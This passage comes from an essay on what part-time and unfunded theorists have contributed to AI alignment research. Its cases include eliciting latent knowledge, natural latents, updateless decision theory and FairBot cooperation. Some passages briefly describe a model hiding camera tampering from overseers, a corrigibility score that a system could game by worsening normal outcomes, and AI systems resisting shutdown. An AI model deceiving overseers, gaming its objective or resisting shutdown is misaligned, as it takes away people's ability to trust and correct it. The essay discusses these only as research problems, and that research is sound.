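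Another forum writer raised a more serious difficulty, which is getting anyone to use the theory. Neural networks are so complex that many different theories each capture part of their behaviour, so no theory is likely to convince a laboratory to abandon work that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Laboratories will also prefer theories that their own staff know and that suit their current models. But paid theorists face this problem too. The founders of Resolution concede that no nonprofit theory group has yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale, and give this as a reason to build a bigger one.

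### Shared blind spots

Defenders of independent work reply that an organisation's staff tend to make the same mistakes. The founders of Resolution believe that safety research at the AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and they stayed outside the companies partly to avoid being drawn into the same work. OpenAI itself has argued for "uncorrelated" outside research in case today's dominant methods fail.

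Publication rules narrow the choice further. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Nonprofits don't have this problem, but many of them depend on the same few donors. One of these, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is Transformer's main funder and, so far, Resolution's only one.

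An independent researcher's errors are useful to the field only if they differ from the errors others make, and working alone does not guarantee that. Conjecture wanted unusual thinkers for Refine but advertised mostly on forums and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that many alignment researchers come from. The applicants were alike in many ways, and the organiser saw no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. When *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field about its mistakes, common answers included too much reliance on theoretical argument, too much insularity and too little independent thought. A part-time theorist who learned the subject from the same forums may well have all three faults, and has no colleagues to point them out.

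## The case for small, checkable contributions

A third, more modest position is that a part-time theorist should not expect to found a research programme but can add pieces that other people use, which is close to what Byrnes first hoped to do. This position is compatible with most of the case for organisations. Mentors, colleagues and long uninterrupted days all help, but they help much more with some tasks than with others, so a part-time theorist should look for the tasks that need them least.

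### Four tests for a task

A task suits someone with few hours if it passes four tests:

- It divides into parts. A person who works for two hours on Tuesday and three on Saturday needs places to stop and pick up again.
- It needs little equipment. A laptop and perhaps some algebra software should be enough.
- It needs little unpublished context. Whatever the person has to know is in papers and posts, not in the heads of a research group.
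- A reader can check it quickly. The researchers who might use a result will not spend a week on a stranger's manuscript.

Learning the context can take longer than part-time researchers expect. When Altair advertised a fellowship in *Work with me on agent foundations*, he asked for 20 hours a week because the problems can take a lot of concentrated work before anyone makes progress. In an earlier AI Safety Camp project, he needed about six weeks to bring people up to speed on a single problem. At the camp's usual ten hours a week, that is about 60 hours, or an eighth of a part-time researcher's year.

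The tests measure only whether a task fits into a few hours a week. A lemma that nobody needs can pass all four.

### A counterexample in full

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show. If a plan involves tampering with the cameras, the predicted picture looks fine. The model may contain the information that the picture is false, but nobody has a reliable way to extract it.

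A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, published a simple proposal called contrast-consistent search. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the language model's internal activations for both. It then adjusts the activations to remove the obvious difference between the words "Yes" and "No". A probe, which is a small function trained on the activations, gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, its supposed probability of being true. Call these numbers y for the "Yes" statement and n for the "No" statement. Nobody gives the probe any correct answers. Training instead looks for the probe with the lowest average, over all the questions, of this penalty:

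(y − (1 − n))² + min(y, n)²

The left term is large when the two probabilities do not add up to 1. The right term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. After training, the method answers "yes" if ½(y + 1 − n) is above 0.5. But training does not settle which of the two answers means true, so the researchers work that out afterwards.

The idea was that truth has to be consistent in this way and that few other features inside a model would be. The method seemed to work, with an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for a good method of reading answers from the models' outputs.

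But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can get a perfect score. For example, let h be 1 if a question mentions cats and 0 if it doesn't, and take a probe with y = h and n = 1 − h. A reader can confirm the failure in four steps:

1. Since 1 − n = h, the term on the left is (h − h)² = 0.
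2. Either h or 1 − h is 0, so the term on the right is also 0.
3. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a penalty below 0, and this one is as good as any.
4. The method's answer is ½(h + h) = h, so it answers "yes" exactly when the question mentions cats.

| Question | y | n | Penalty | Method's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
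| Are cats reptiles? | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Are dogs mammals? | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |

This takes a few minutes of school algebra and no knowledge of neural networks. The algebra does not show that training would find the cat probe, or that a real probe could represent it. A defender of the method could still say that training finds truth in practice.

Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, therefore ran experiments as well. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The main experiment used a model with 70 billion parameters, far too large for a laptop. The algebra passes all four tests, and it was enough on its own to show that the method's formula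 doesn't justify trusting the method.

Some counterexamples don't need algebra. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward an AI system when its answers vary with what is actually happening. A system that only repeats what a person would believe wouldn't earn this reward, because it gives the same answer whether a diamond is safe or a thief has faked the camera picture. The counterexample is a system that varies its answers at random. But the center wanted methods that work even in the worst case, and readers who would settle for a method that usually works may not care about this counterexample.

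### The work around one theorem

Several other kinds of small contribution concern a single theorem about concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about their environment but use different internal variables, or latents. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latents are a function of the other's, so that it can translate between them.

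For example, an observer can learn the temperature of the gas in a sealed box from either of two distant samples, and once the observer knows the temperature, neither sample provides any more information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that latent variables with these two properties, which they call natural latents, guarantee a translation, and that no more general conditions guarantee one without further assumptions.

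Inventing a concept like this gave other theorists something to prove theorems about, but such work is poorly suited to part-time research. A half-finished definition is of little use, and a reader cannot tell in an hour whether a finished one is right. Abram Demski wrote *Condensation* (2025) to popularise a related theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, but still referred readers to Eisenstat's paper for the mathematics.

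Checking someone else's theorem suits a part-time researcher much better. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof that whenever a natural latent with some randomness exists, a nearly deterministic one does too, with errors at most about nine times as large. They expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents".

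Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood started working through the proof for practice and perhaps to improve the bound. According to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days making sure. One step relied on an approximation that is accurate only when two probabilities are nearly equal. The proof shrank both probabilities to make this hold, but it used the same factor for each, which left their ratio unchanged. For example, halving 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.1 and 0.05, and one is still twice the other.

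Wentworth and Lorell had come across similar counterexamples but had taken them for numerical error. At first they doubted that the flaw was fatal, but they agreed after looking at the code. The check needed only a public proof and a computer, and the proof came in separate steps. Gillen and Harwood were doing a project with Dovetail, though, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) paid for Harwood's part, so they were not unfunded amateurs. Still, 20 hours is only two weeks' work for someone with ten hours a week.

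Smaller theorems followed. Within about two weeks, Lorell (2025) had proved a replacement for the failed step, using a different measure of error. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood posted a lemma with a short proof that limits the size of certain errors, and remarked that nothing else in the update used it. A researcher can also find a manageable theorem by dropping an assumption from a published one. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announces a talk by Santiago Cifuentes, who took a theorem that general agents contain models of their world and extended it to agents that behave randomly and see only part of their surroundings.

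More ambitious theorems take longer to assess. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves an upper bound on the probability that an AI system, or any system it creates, breaks safety rules such as the rule against preventing its own shutdown. A reader has to check the proofs and then decide whether real systems would learn their objectives as accurately as the theorem assumes.

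In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof of the original theorem in *Redux*, after about a month of work with AI models. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lorell declined to write it out in prose because it is so ugly. It allows errors up to 1,771 times as large, rather than nine times. Commenters soon cut this factor to 698 and later to 96. Numerical searches suggest the true figure is about 2.

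A person still has to make sure that the AI has proved the right theorem. A proof can pass the computer's check even when its formal statement does not match the original mathematics. *Lean Atlas* (2026) calls this "semantic hallucination" and presents a tool that picks out the definitions a person still needs to read. One commenter on *Redux* had written the conjecture in Lean without AI help before Lorell's announcement. The commenter then connected Lorell's proof to this version with a little extra code, and no longer needed to trust any AI output. Work like this is close to an ideal evening task, since it takes only published definitions and the computer does most of the checking.

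It was also worth doing because the earlier failure gave people a reason to doubt the theorem. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean. That theorem shows that anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences about gambles acts as if maximising expected utility. Economists have relied on it since the 1940s, so a machine-checked proof adds little confidence. The paper also formally defines an aligned AI system, but a computer cannot check whether that definition captures what people want.

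The discussion of *Redux* produced an impossibility result too. A commenter disliked that the theorem adds different kinds of error. They proposed a stronger version in which the deterministic latent has to explain the connection between two observations at least as well as the random one does, and only the remaining errors may grow. Someone else, who admitted that they didn't understand the subject, posted a counterexample to this version by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.

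In the counterexample, X is a fair coin toss and Y is an unreliable copy of it. A random latent shows X with probability one in a thousand and is otherwise blank. It explains a tiny part of the connection between X and Y, and its remaining error is a thousandth of the uncertainty in the copying. A deterministic latent cannot be blank most of the time unless it is always blank, in which case it explains nothing. Otherwise, its remaining error is at least the whole uncertainty in the copying, a thousand times that of the random latent. Making the random latent show X even more rarely increases this ratio without limit. The commenter who had proposed the stronger version agreed that it was false and started on a weaker one.

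### Criticism, exposition and links to other fields

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose building AI systems whose overriding aim is to help designated people guide, correct and control them. Harms had already tried to express this aim as a formula, which scored an AI system on how far a person's actions served that person's values, minus a baseline. About a year later, Harms noticed that the baseline was made up of cases where people's actions match their real values. A system could raise its score by making the outcomes terrible in those cases, which are the normal ones in real life.

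Harms dropped the formula and added warnings to the original posts. Anyone could have found the error with a few lines of algebra, but few people had examined the mathematics and none had noticed it.

Criticism of the strategy behind a formula takes longer to judge. Harms had hoped that developers could start with an imperfectly corrigible system and improve it step by step, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a basin. He changed his mind about this too, after Gillen persuaded him that the image was misleading because a small change to a mind may make a big difference to how corrigible it is. But no short calculation can settle whether Gillen is right.

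Exposition is easier to divide up. Natural latents and condensation are both theories of when different agents will form the same concepts. Participants in a research residency first worked out the mathematical relationship between them in March 2026, showing, for example, that the theorem about when two natural latents agree is a special case of a theorem about condensation. A newcomer can now learn how the theories are related without comparing two sets of definitions, and the theories' inventors can check the comparison quickly. Both theories were already public, so the work needed little inside knowledge.

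The links a researcher can draw to other disciplines depend on what they already know. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) uses philosophical analysis to examine whether the leading informal and mathematical versions of the problem support the claim that advanced AI systems will be catastrophically hard to switch off. It concludes that a clearer account could undermine some traditional arguments that AI poses an existential risk, and that some technical solutions have a high "safety tax", the burden that making a system safe places on developers. The paper is too recent to have had much effect. A philosopher could examine one version of the problem at a time using published work, but a reader would need to follow the whole argument to judge it.

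| Kind of work | Divides into parts | Little equipment | Little unpublished context | Quick to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New concept or definition | no | yes | no | no |
| Counterexample to a proposal | partly | usually | yes | yes |
| Small theorem or impossibility result | partly | yes | yes, if it builds on a published result | the proof is, the assumptions may not be |
| Machine-checked version | yes | mostly, though AI models help | yes | yes, once someone has read the definitions |
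| Criticism of an agenda | yes | yes | partly | only if it concerns a formula or proof |
| Exposition | yes | yes | yes | yes, for the original theorists |
| Link to another discipline | partly | yes | yes, for someone who knows the other field | rarely |

### Whether small pieces matter

Agent foundations has no agreed framework, so it is less clear where a small result fits than it would be in a mature science. Altair writes in *About this wiki* that most researchers would accept very few statements about the field without changing them. Reducing a constant from 1,771 to 96 has no value to someone who thinks natural latents are the wrong way to study concepts. Even one of the people working on the *Redux* bounds did not consider the problem particularly important for the wider agenda.

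Small results also take longer than they seem to. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* concludes that making any useful, communicable progress in agent foundations seems to take more than three months, although Altair partly attributes this to his own lack of skill. At the 20 hours a week he advertised, three months is about 260 hours, more than half of a part-time researcher's year. The fellows did produce four explanatory posts and two small original results.

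The best reply is that negative results save other people's time and don't require an agreed framework, because a counterexample tests a proposal by the proposal's own assumptions. A reader can see that the cat probe has a penalty of zero without believing that contrast-consistent search matters. Hobbhahn recommends committing from the start to publish something even if nothing works, which would also show other people what not to try.

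The natural latents case shows how hard it is to estimate the time saved. Gillen and Harwood found the flaw within two months, before Wentworth and Lorell had built much on a theorem they planned to use everywhere. But the theorem turned out to be true, so later work that relied only on its conclusion would have needed weaker bounds rather than a fresh start. The failed step was more serious, and Wentworth and Lorell thought at the time that it was probably a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory.

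Refuting a proposal saves time only if someone intends to use it, so a part-time theorist who wants to be useful should look for claims that others are about to build on, especially those few people have checked.

### Learning and paid work

*Some advice on independent research* distinguishes research, which aims to advance the field's knowledge, from upskilling, which aims to improve one person's skills. Hobbhahn advises people to decide how much of each they want before starting. Many people who asked him for advice about independent research realised while talking to him that they mainly wanted to understand and replicate existing work.

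A project that fails as research can still build the researcher's skills. Altair asks his fellows to write explanatory posts partly because writing shows them exactly what they don't yet understand. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a new proof, worked out as an exercise, of a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell. The proof replaces their causal diagrams with a short piece of algebra, so it may help other readers too. Gillen and Harwood were also trying to learn when they found the flaw.

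Small contributions can lead to paid work too. Hobbhahn points out that independent researchers receive no degree or certificate and have to create their own evidence of ability. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge was mostly meant to find people the Alignment Research Center might hire. In April 2026, the Oxford Mathematical Institute advertised a paid ten-week fellowship at Dovetail, full-time or part-time, for people with strong mathematical research ability, whether or not they had worked on AI safety. A sound proof about natural latents would be good evidence of that ability even if nobody used the result.

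Learning adds to the field only if the person later uses it. Someone who intends to move into full-time research can reasonably spend most of a year of evenings learning. Someone who plans to keep an unrelated job will have only their evenings to use what they learn, so more of a project's value has to come from its results. Taking a research job also adds less to the field than it first appears to, since the organisation might otherwise have hired the next-best applicant.

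## What part-time and unfunded theorists have produced

Two of the better-known results in agent foundations came largely from people who weren't paid to work on alignment. Wei Dai developed updateless decision theory while living on money from software he had written earlier. Vladimir Slepnev, a software engineer, worked out how two differently written programs can cooperate by proving facts about each other. Steven Byrnes began his work on brain-like AI while working full-time and raising young children. The three had very different amounts of free time, and all had help from other people.

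### Updateless decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. In the standard account, an agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed and then takes the best available action. In updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent instead chooses the best policy, meaning a complete plan for every possible observation, using only the beliefs it had before observing anything. It then follows that policy whatever it observes.

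This matters in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted to the discussion site LessWrong in March 2009. Omega, a very good predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Should the agent pay?

Dai wrote the puzzle as a short computer program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, his August 2009 post introducing the theory. The agent starts with $100. If Omega never makes a mistake, the results are:

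| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that has updated on seeing heads considers only the heads column and refuses, while an updateless agent considers the expected balance and pays. If Omega predicts either policy correctly with probability p, the expected balance is 50 + 5,000p dollars for paying and 5,100 − 5,000p dollars for refusing, so paying is better as long as p is above 50.5%.

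The two most common decision theories recommend refusing to pay Omega once the coin has landed, but agreeing to pay if Omega asks before the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that this kind of inconsistency could matter for AI safety because it gives a system an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky.

Dai's original version chose the best output for whatever input the agent had received. In February 2010 he changed it to choose a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for the expected utility of a policy f:

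EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over every possible history E. M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to that history if it follows policy f, and U(E) is how much it values the history. The agent finds the policy with the highest total, then looks up what that policy prescribes for its actual input. Finding M is the hard part, because it requires probabilities for mathematical facts the agent has not had time to work out. Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this and left the problem open.

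#### Dai's time and money

Dai writes in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* that he began his career in cryptography, had a bad experience with peer review, and avoided academia. Income from a software product let him stop paid work in his late twenties and do research as a hobby. He was therefore independent and unfunded, but he didn't have to fit his research into ten hours a week. He doesn't say how many hours he worked, though he considered himself lazy compared with many of his peers.

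The idea took more than a decade to develop. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a March 1998 message about probability and decision theory on a mailing list that Dai had launched that January. In a 2002 message, *decision theory papers*, Dai asked the list who else was interested in how decision theory applies if all possible universes exist. He posted an early version of UDT there in 2006.

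Dai had started from a different problem, how to assign probabilities when there may be many copies of the reasoner. He could not solve it, but noticed that he could avoid it if the agent never updated. Only one other person, the cryptographer Hal Finney, seriously tried to understand the early version. That version was also needlessly complicated, because Dai had noticed that his agent would cooperate with an identical twin where the textbooks recommend defecting, and he had added complications to make it defect.

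Two people on LessWrong helped Dai simplify his old idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky had hinted that cooperating with a twin could be rational, and Nesov's puzzle seemed to fit the idea. The finished theory was Dai's ninth post on the site, four months after his first. It is a good example of the cross-fertilisation he praises in *Forum participation as a research strategy*, but he brought eleven years of thinking to the forum.

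#### Whether someone else would have found it

Yudkowsky had a related theory that he was deliberately not publishing. By Dai's account, Yudkowsky used it as a test, asking people at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) to reconstruct it from hints. None of them came close before Dai posted. This is unusually good evidence about counterfactual impact, because an organisation was working on nearly the same problem at the same time without success.

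Others were close to the same idea, however. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* records that Gary Drescher, who had written a book on the subject, proposed a rival theory one week after Dai's post. It also records that the philosopher David Gauthier had argued for choosing whole policies in 1994, and that Christopher Meacham published a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010. Dai thinks somebody might eventually have come up with something like UDT, but that people would probably have treated it as one idea among many. He probably brought the idea forward by a few years at most, and made it much more prominent in alignment than it would otherwise have been.

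Paid theorists used updateless decision theory (UDT). *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report from an Oxford institute, calls its theory "nothing but the Anthropic version" of UDT, where "anthropic" refers to reasoning about one's own existence as an observer. MIRI's 2017 functional decision theory is also closely related. UDT meets the most demanding standard for a substantial contribution because it changed what paid theorists worked on.

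It is less clear that the work has made AI safer. Many philosophers reject this family of theories. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay by a critic, uses a puzzle in which an agent can see the contents of two boxes and take one or both. Taking both guarantees $1,000 more, yet people who take only one usually leave much richer, because a predictor has rewarded them for being the sort of person who takes one. Defenders of functional decision theory judge a pattern of behaviour by its results, but supporters of the standard account dispute that test. Dai now sees UDT as useful to alignment mainly in an indirect way, because it shows how hard decision theory is and so how unlikely people are to get it right in a hurry.

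### Programs that prove they will cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player instead submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. In the 1980s, game theorists found that a program could safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. This approach is fragile, because two such programs will defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code.

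Slepnev proposed a more flexible method in his 2010 forum post *AI cooperation in practice*. His program searches all proofs up to some enormous length for one that it will make the same choice as its opponent, and cooperates if it finds one. He said he might have a proof that two such programs would cooperate even if they were written very differently, but he wasn't sure because he had studied the subject for only four days. At a reader's request, he put the argument on the site's wiki under the username Cousin it, and other readers checked it.

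The version that became standard is even simpler. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines FairBot as a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

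When FairBot meets another FairBot, each searches for a proof about the other, so it seems just as consistent for both to find nothing and defect as for both to cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles which happens. If □P means "Peano arithmetic proves P", the theorem says that whenever Peano arithmetic proves "□P implies P", it also proves P.

Take two FairBots, possibly in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Peano arithmetic can prove each of these steps:

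1. □A implies B, because FairBot 2 cooperates if it can prove that FairBot 1 does. In the same way, □B implies A.
2. Putting these together, if □A and □B both hold, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" also gives a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
4. From steps 2 and 3, □(A and B) implies "A and B".
5. Step 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as P. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".

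Since the proof exists, each FairBot finds it and cooperates. A real program has to stop searching at some point, but a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result if the limit is high enough.

FairBot's one weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect. The paper's improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this proof using a slightly stronger set of axioms.

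| Program | Against its own kind | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching program | cooperates only with exact copies | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | defects | defects |

#### From a forum post to a paper

MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) is a history of the result based on conversations with many of the people involved. It starts with later work by Slepnev and Nesov in December 2011 and gives each person's job at the time.

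| Person | Position | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Slepnev | Google engineer, Zurich | Formal model of UDT; found a fatal flaw in an early program by LaVictoire |
| Vladimir Nesov | computer science graduate student, Moscow | Formal model of UDT, with Slepnev |
| Nisan Stiennon | mathematics graduate student, Stanford | Applied the model to cooperation in Peano arithmetic |
| Patrick LaVictoire | postdoctoral mathematician, Madison | Repaired the flawed program and wrote the paper |
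| Mihály Barasz | Google engineer, Zurich | Software that works out what two such programs will do, with Herreshoff |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Google engineer, San Francisco Bay Area | The same software |
| Paul Christiano | computer science graduate student, Berkeley | PrudentBot |
| Benja Fallenstein | graduate student, Bristol | Found and repaired a gap in the paper's argument |

None of these eight worked for MIRI at the time, although Yudkowsky, who also contributed, did. Several had university posts that gave them time to think and people to talk to. The engineers are closer to someone who does theory in the evenings, but MIRI's history doesn't include how many hours they spent on this work. Slepnev later wrote in *I'm open for projects (sort of)* that he had a mathematics degree and had left Google as a senior engineer. He already had a background in mathematics when he came to this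 branch of logic in 2010.

The unpaid work went slowly. In May 2012 Slepnev posted part of a draft paper, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, and admitted that he had "no clue about academic writing". Readers found places where the argument about proof lengths needed more care, and suggested more conventional notation. The 2014 paper cites a Slepnev draft that was still unpublished. LaVictoire got little reaction to his posts until he visited the Bay Area in July 2012 and talked to Yudkowsky, Stiennon and Christiano.

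In April 2013 MIRI, a small organisation, paid for a workshop at which the scattered group achieved more than it had in the previous six months. LaVictoire began with a tutorial on his program. By the end, the participants had defined the general class of programs that includes FairBot, started checking by computer how these programs behave, and invented PrudentBot. LaVictoire said in his June 2013 announcement that the paper came out of this workshop but had begun with ideas on LessWrong.

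Academics might have been slow to find the result without LessWrong. They had known since the 1980s about programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves, and Löb's theorem is older still, but apparently nobody had combined the two in a quarter of a century. But once people on LessWrong were asking how different AI systems might cooperate, several of them knew the necessary logic. If Slepnev had not found the proof in 2010, Stiennon or LaVictoire could plausibly have found it by 2012 or 2013.

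The result still interests researchers. In the February 2026 interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan asked a PhD student who studies programs that cooperate by simulating each other whether they can work alongside programs that rely on proofs. But one of Slepnev's first readers doubted that the original method would ever be practical. The reader guessed that a home computer could search all proofs up to a length of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500, while Slepnev thought the necessary proof might have a length of 10,000. Another sceptic argued that it is fairly easy to prove new theorems about a kind of agent that nobody else studies.

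### Byrnes and brain-like AI

Byrnes is the only one of the three who clearly did his early work part-time. He was a physicist with a full-time job when he took up alignment in March 2019, and he had few relevant qualifications and did not know the field. He started with an introductory talk, then blogged about some original ideas that he later decided were bad. He wrote about other ideas in his free time for about a year.

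In June 2020 Byrnes started looking for money to work full-time, since he did not want to move to another city for a job. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, turned him down and told him what his application lacked, but he had too little time to do much about it. Other people passed the application around, and a few months later a different donor offered him a grant. When he announced a year of full-time work, he wrote that until then he had been researching and blogging in "little bits of time squeezed between work and kids".

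Byrnes planned to spend the year learning what algorithms the human brain runs and applying this to the safety of advanced AI. In the work that followed, he divides the brain into two parts. One part, including the cortex, learns almost everything from scratch during a person's life. The other, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company, and so steers what the first part learns to want. If engineers build AI with a similar design, they will have to write the equivalent of these drives themselves. Byrnes wants to know what makes people tend to be nice to friends and family, because something similar might work in such an AI.

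Byrnes was already posting versions of his division of the brain into a learning part and a steering part before he had funding. He did most of his detailed work on social drives after he was funded. About a year of spare time was enough for him to find a promising direction and show it to a donor, but he needed to work full-time to develop it.

Byrnes is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, according to the Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes*. He had a PhD in physics before he started, so he already knew how to do research. Another researcher with a grant from the same donor was excited by how different Byrnes's plan was from their own, which suggests he was not duplicating much of other people's work. But nobody has built an AI system with the drives he is looking for, so it is too early to say how much difference his work makes to safety.

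Smaller candidates have appeared in the past two years. Dai was still living on his own money when he published his argument about illegible problems in November 2025. In August 2026, commenters quickly improved the error bound in Lorell's new proof about natural latents, though it is unclear how many of them were unpaid. Neither contribution has had time to change what other theorists do the way UDT did.

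### A result from a paid team

Logical induction, MIRI's best-known theoretical result, addresses the problem Dai left open in 2009 of how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. Five MIRI researchers, including Scott Garrabrant and Nate Soares, published it in 2016.

Their method works like a betting market. Each mathematical statement has a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the contract's price is the agent's probability for that statement. Suppose the agent prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader can keep selling these contracts and make unlimited money. A logical inductor is an agent whose prices prevent this for any trader that uses a reasonably fast procedure and can lose only a limited amount.

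The researchers proved that an algorithm can set prices in this way, though it is far too slow to use. The algorithm includes more possible traders over time, and each day it searches for prices at which their combined bets make essentially no profit. The researchers then derived many other properties from the same condition. For example, the agent's beliefs become consistent in the long run, and it learns to trust its own future beliefs in most circumstances.

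"Logical Induction" is more than 100 pages long, and its parts depend on each other. Changing the definition of a trader could break theorems throughout the paper, so its authors had to keep all of it in mind. Five people working full-time for four weeks put in about 800 hours. One person with ten hours a week would need a year and a half to match that, and would probably forget some of the argument along the way. Someone working part-time might have had the idea of a market, but would have struggled to develop it this far.

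Soares's own career also supports this. He was working at Google when MIRI invited him to become a research associate, and about a year later he was a full-time researcher there. That year he wrote twelve papers, nine of them as the main author. Few people could write that many in their evenings, but he was unusually productive before he joined, so the job doesn't fully explain his output.

Logical induction also changed the direction of MIRI's research. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes how its theorists moved from agents that prove things to agents that predict them. The change partly solved the long-standing problem of how an agent can trust its own reasoning. But Löb's theorem no longer applied, so the theorists had to look for a replacement for the method that made FairBot cooperate. Paid staff can switch frameworks in a year or so, but a part-time theorist who had spent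 that year learning about FairBot would have had to start again.

### Attempts that produced little

Richard Möhn gives the fullest account of a failed attempt in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, which looks back on his four years in Japan. He says he always doubted whether his research was useful, whereas he could see when a piece of software worked.

One of his readers gave up on alignment in about 2005, returned to it in 2017, and now treats it as an unpaid hobby. This reader thinks they may have something to offer in neglected areas but finds it hard to say whether any of their work will matter. A reader of Dai's essay on his cognitive edge had applied to alignment organisations without success and tried a few simple experiments. They found it very hard to get a publishable result, and wondered whether any funding they might get would do more good if it went to someone more talented.

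Capable people can also work hard and contribute nothing new. One reader of *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 forum post, had been trying to invent a better decision theory as a personal challenge and had avoided reading what others had written. They had informally reached much the same solution as Dai. The thinking was impressive, but it had no counterfactual impact because Dai had already published.

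A researcher interviewing people starting careers in AI safety told Möhn that many of them were in the position he had just left. She made what she called a wild guess that most would quit after a few years unless someone created better support. She had only just started the interviews, so this is weak evidence, but it is one of the few comments on how often people fail.

### Why success stories cannot give a success rate

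Judging part-time theorists by Dai, Slepnev and Byrnes risks survivorship bias, because their success makes them much easier to find than theorists who wrote three posts and then stopped. If 30 people had made a serious attempt and three had succeeded, the success rate would be 10%. If 3,000 had tried, it would be 0.1%. The three success stories would be the same in both cases, so a newcomer cannot tell from them which rate is closer to the truth.

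UDT shows that someone without a research job can produce an idea that paid theorists use, and Byrnes's history shows that someone can make a useful start alongside a full-time job. But none of the three cases shows someone producing a decisive idea in ten hours a week and continuing at that pace. Dai had no job, Slepnev's proof needed an organisation and several other people to become a paper, and Byrnes went full-time.

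The same bias affects explanations of success. Dai suspects his advantage came from a combination of high but not exceptional intelligence, self-doubt learned in cryptography, and freedom from institutional pressure. He also considers luck. Many people may have had the same combination and produced nothing, in which case copying him would not help. Finding out would require comparing those people with the ones who succeeded.

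Some of the missing cases may be successes. Dai says that people ignored several of his ideas for so long that he had given up hope of recognition before someone rediscovered or popularised them. An equally able but less persistent theorist might have left good work on a mailing list that nobody reads any more. Counting only famous results would then make the success rate look too low. Failures are probably much more common than forgotten successes, but nobody has counted either.

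When these people started also matters, so even an accurate success rate for 2009 would be a poor guide to the present. Dai says he picked "low hanging fruits", and in 2009 very few people were looking for them in alignment theory. Someone who starts in 2026 has more to read and more competitors, but also better tools and many more people to ask.

A useful estimate would start with a list of everyone who began this work in a given year, made before their results were known, and would follow all of them. No such list exists for part-time alignment theorists. Prize contests come closer, because their organisers know how many people entered as well as who won.

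## Prize contests and studies of solo and team science

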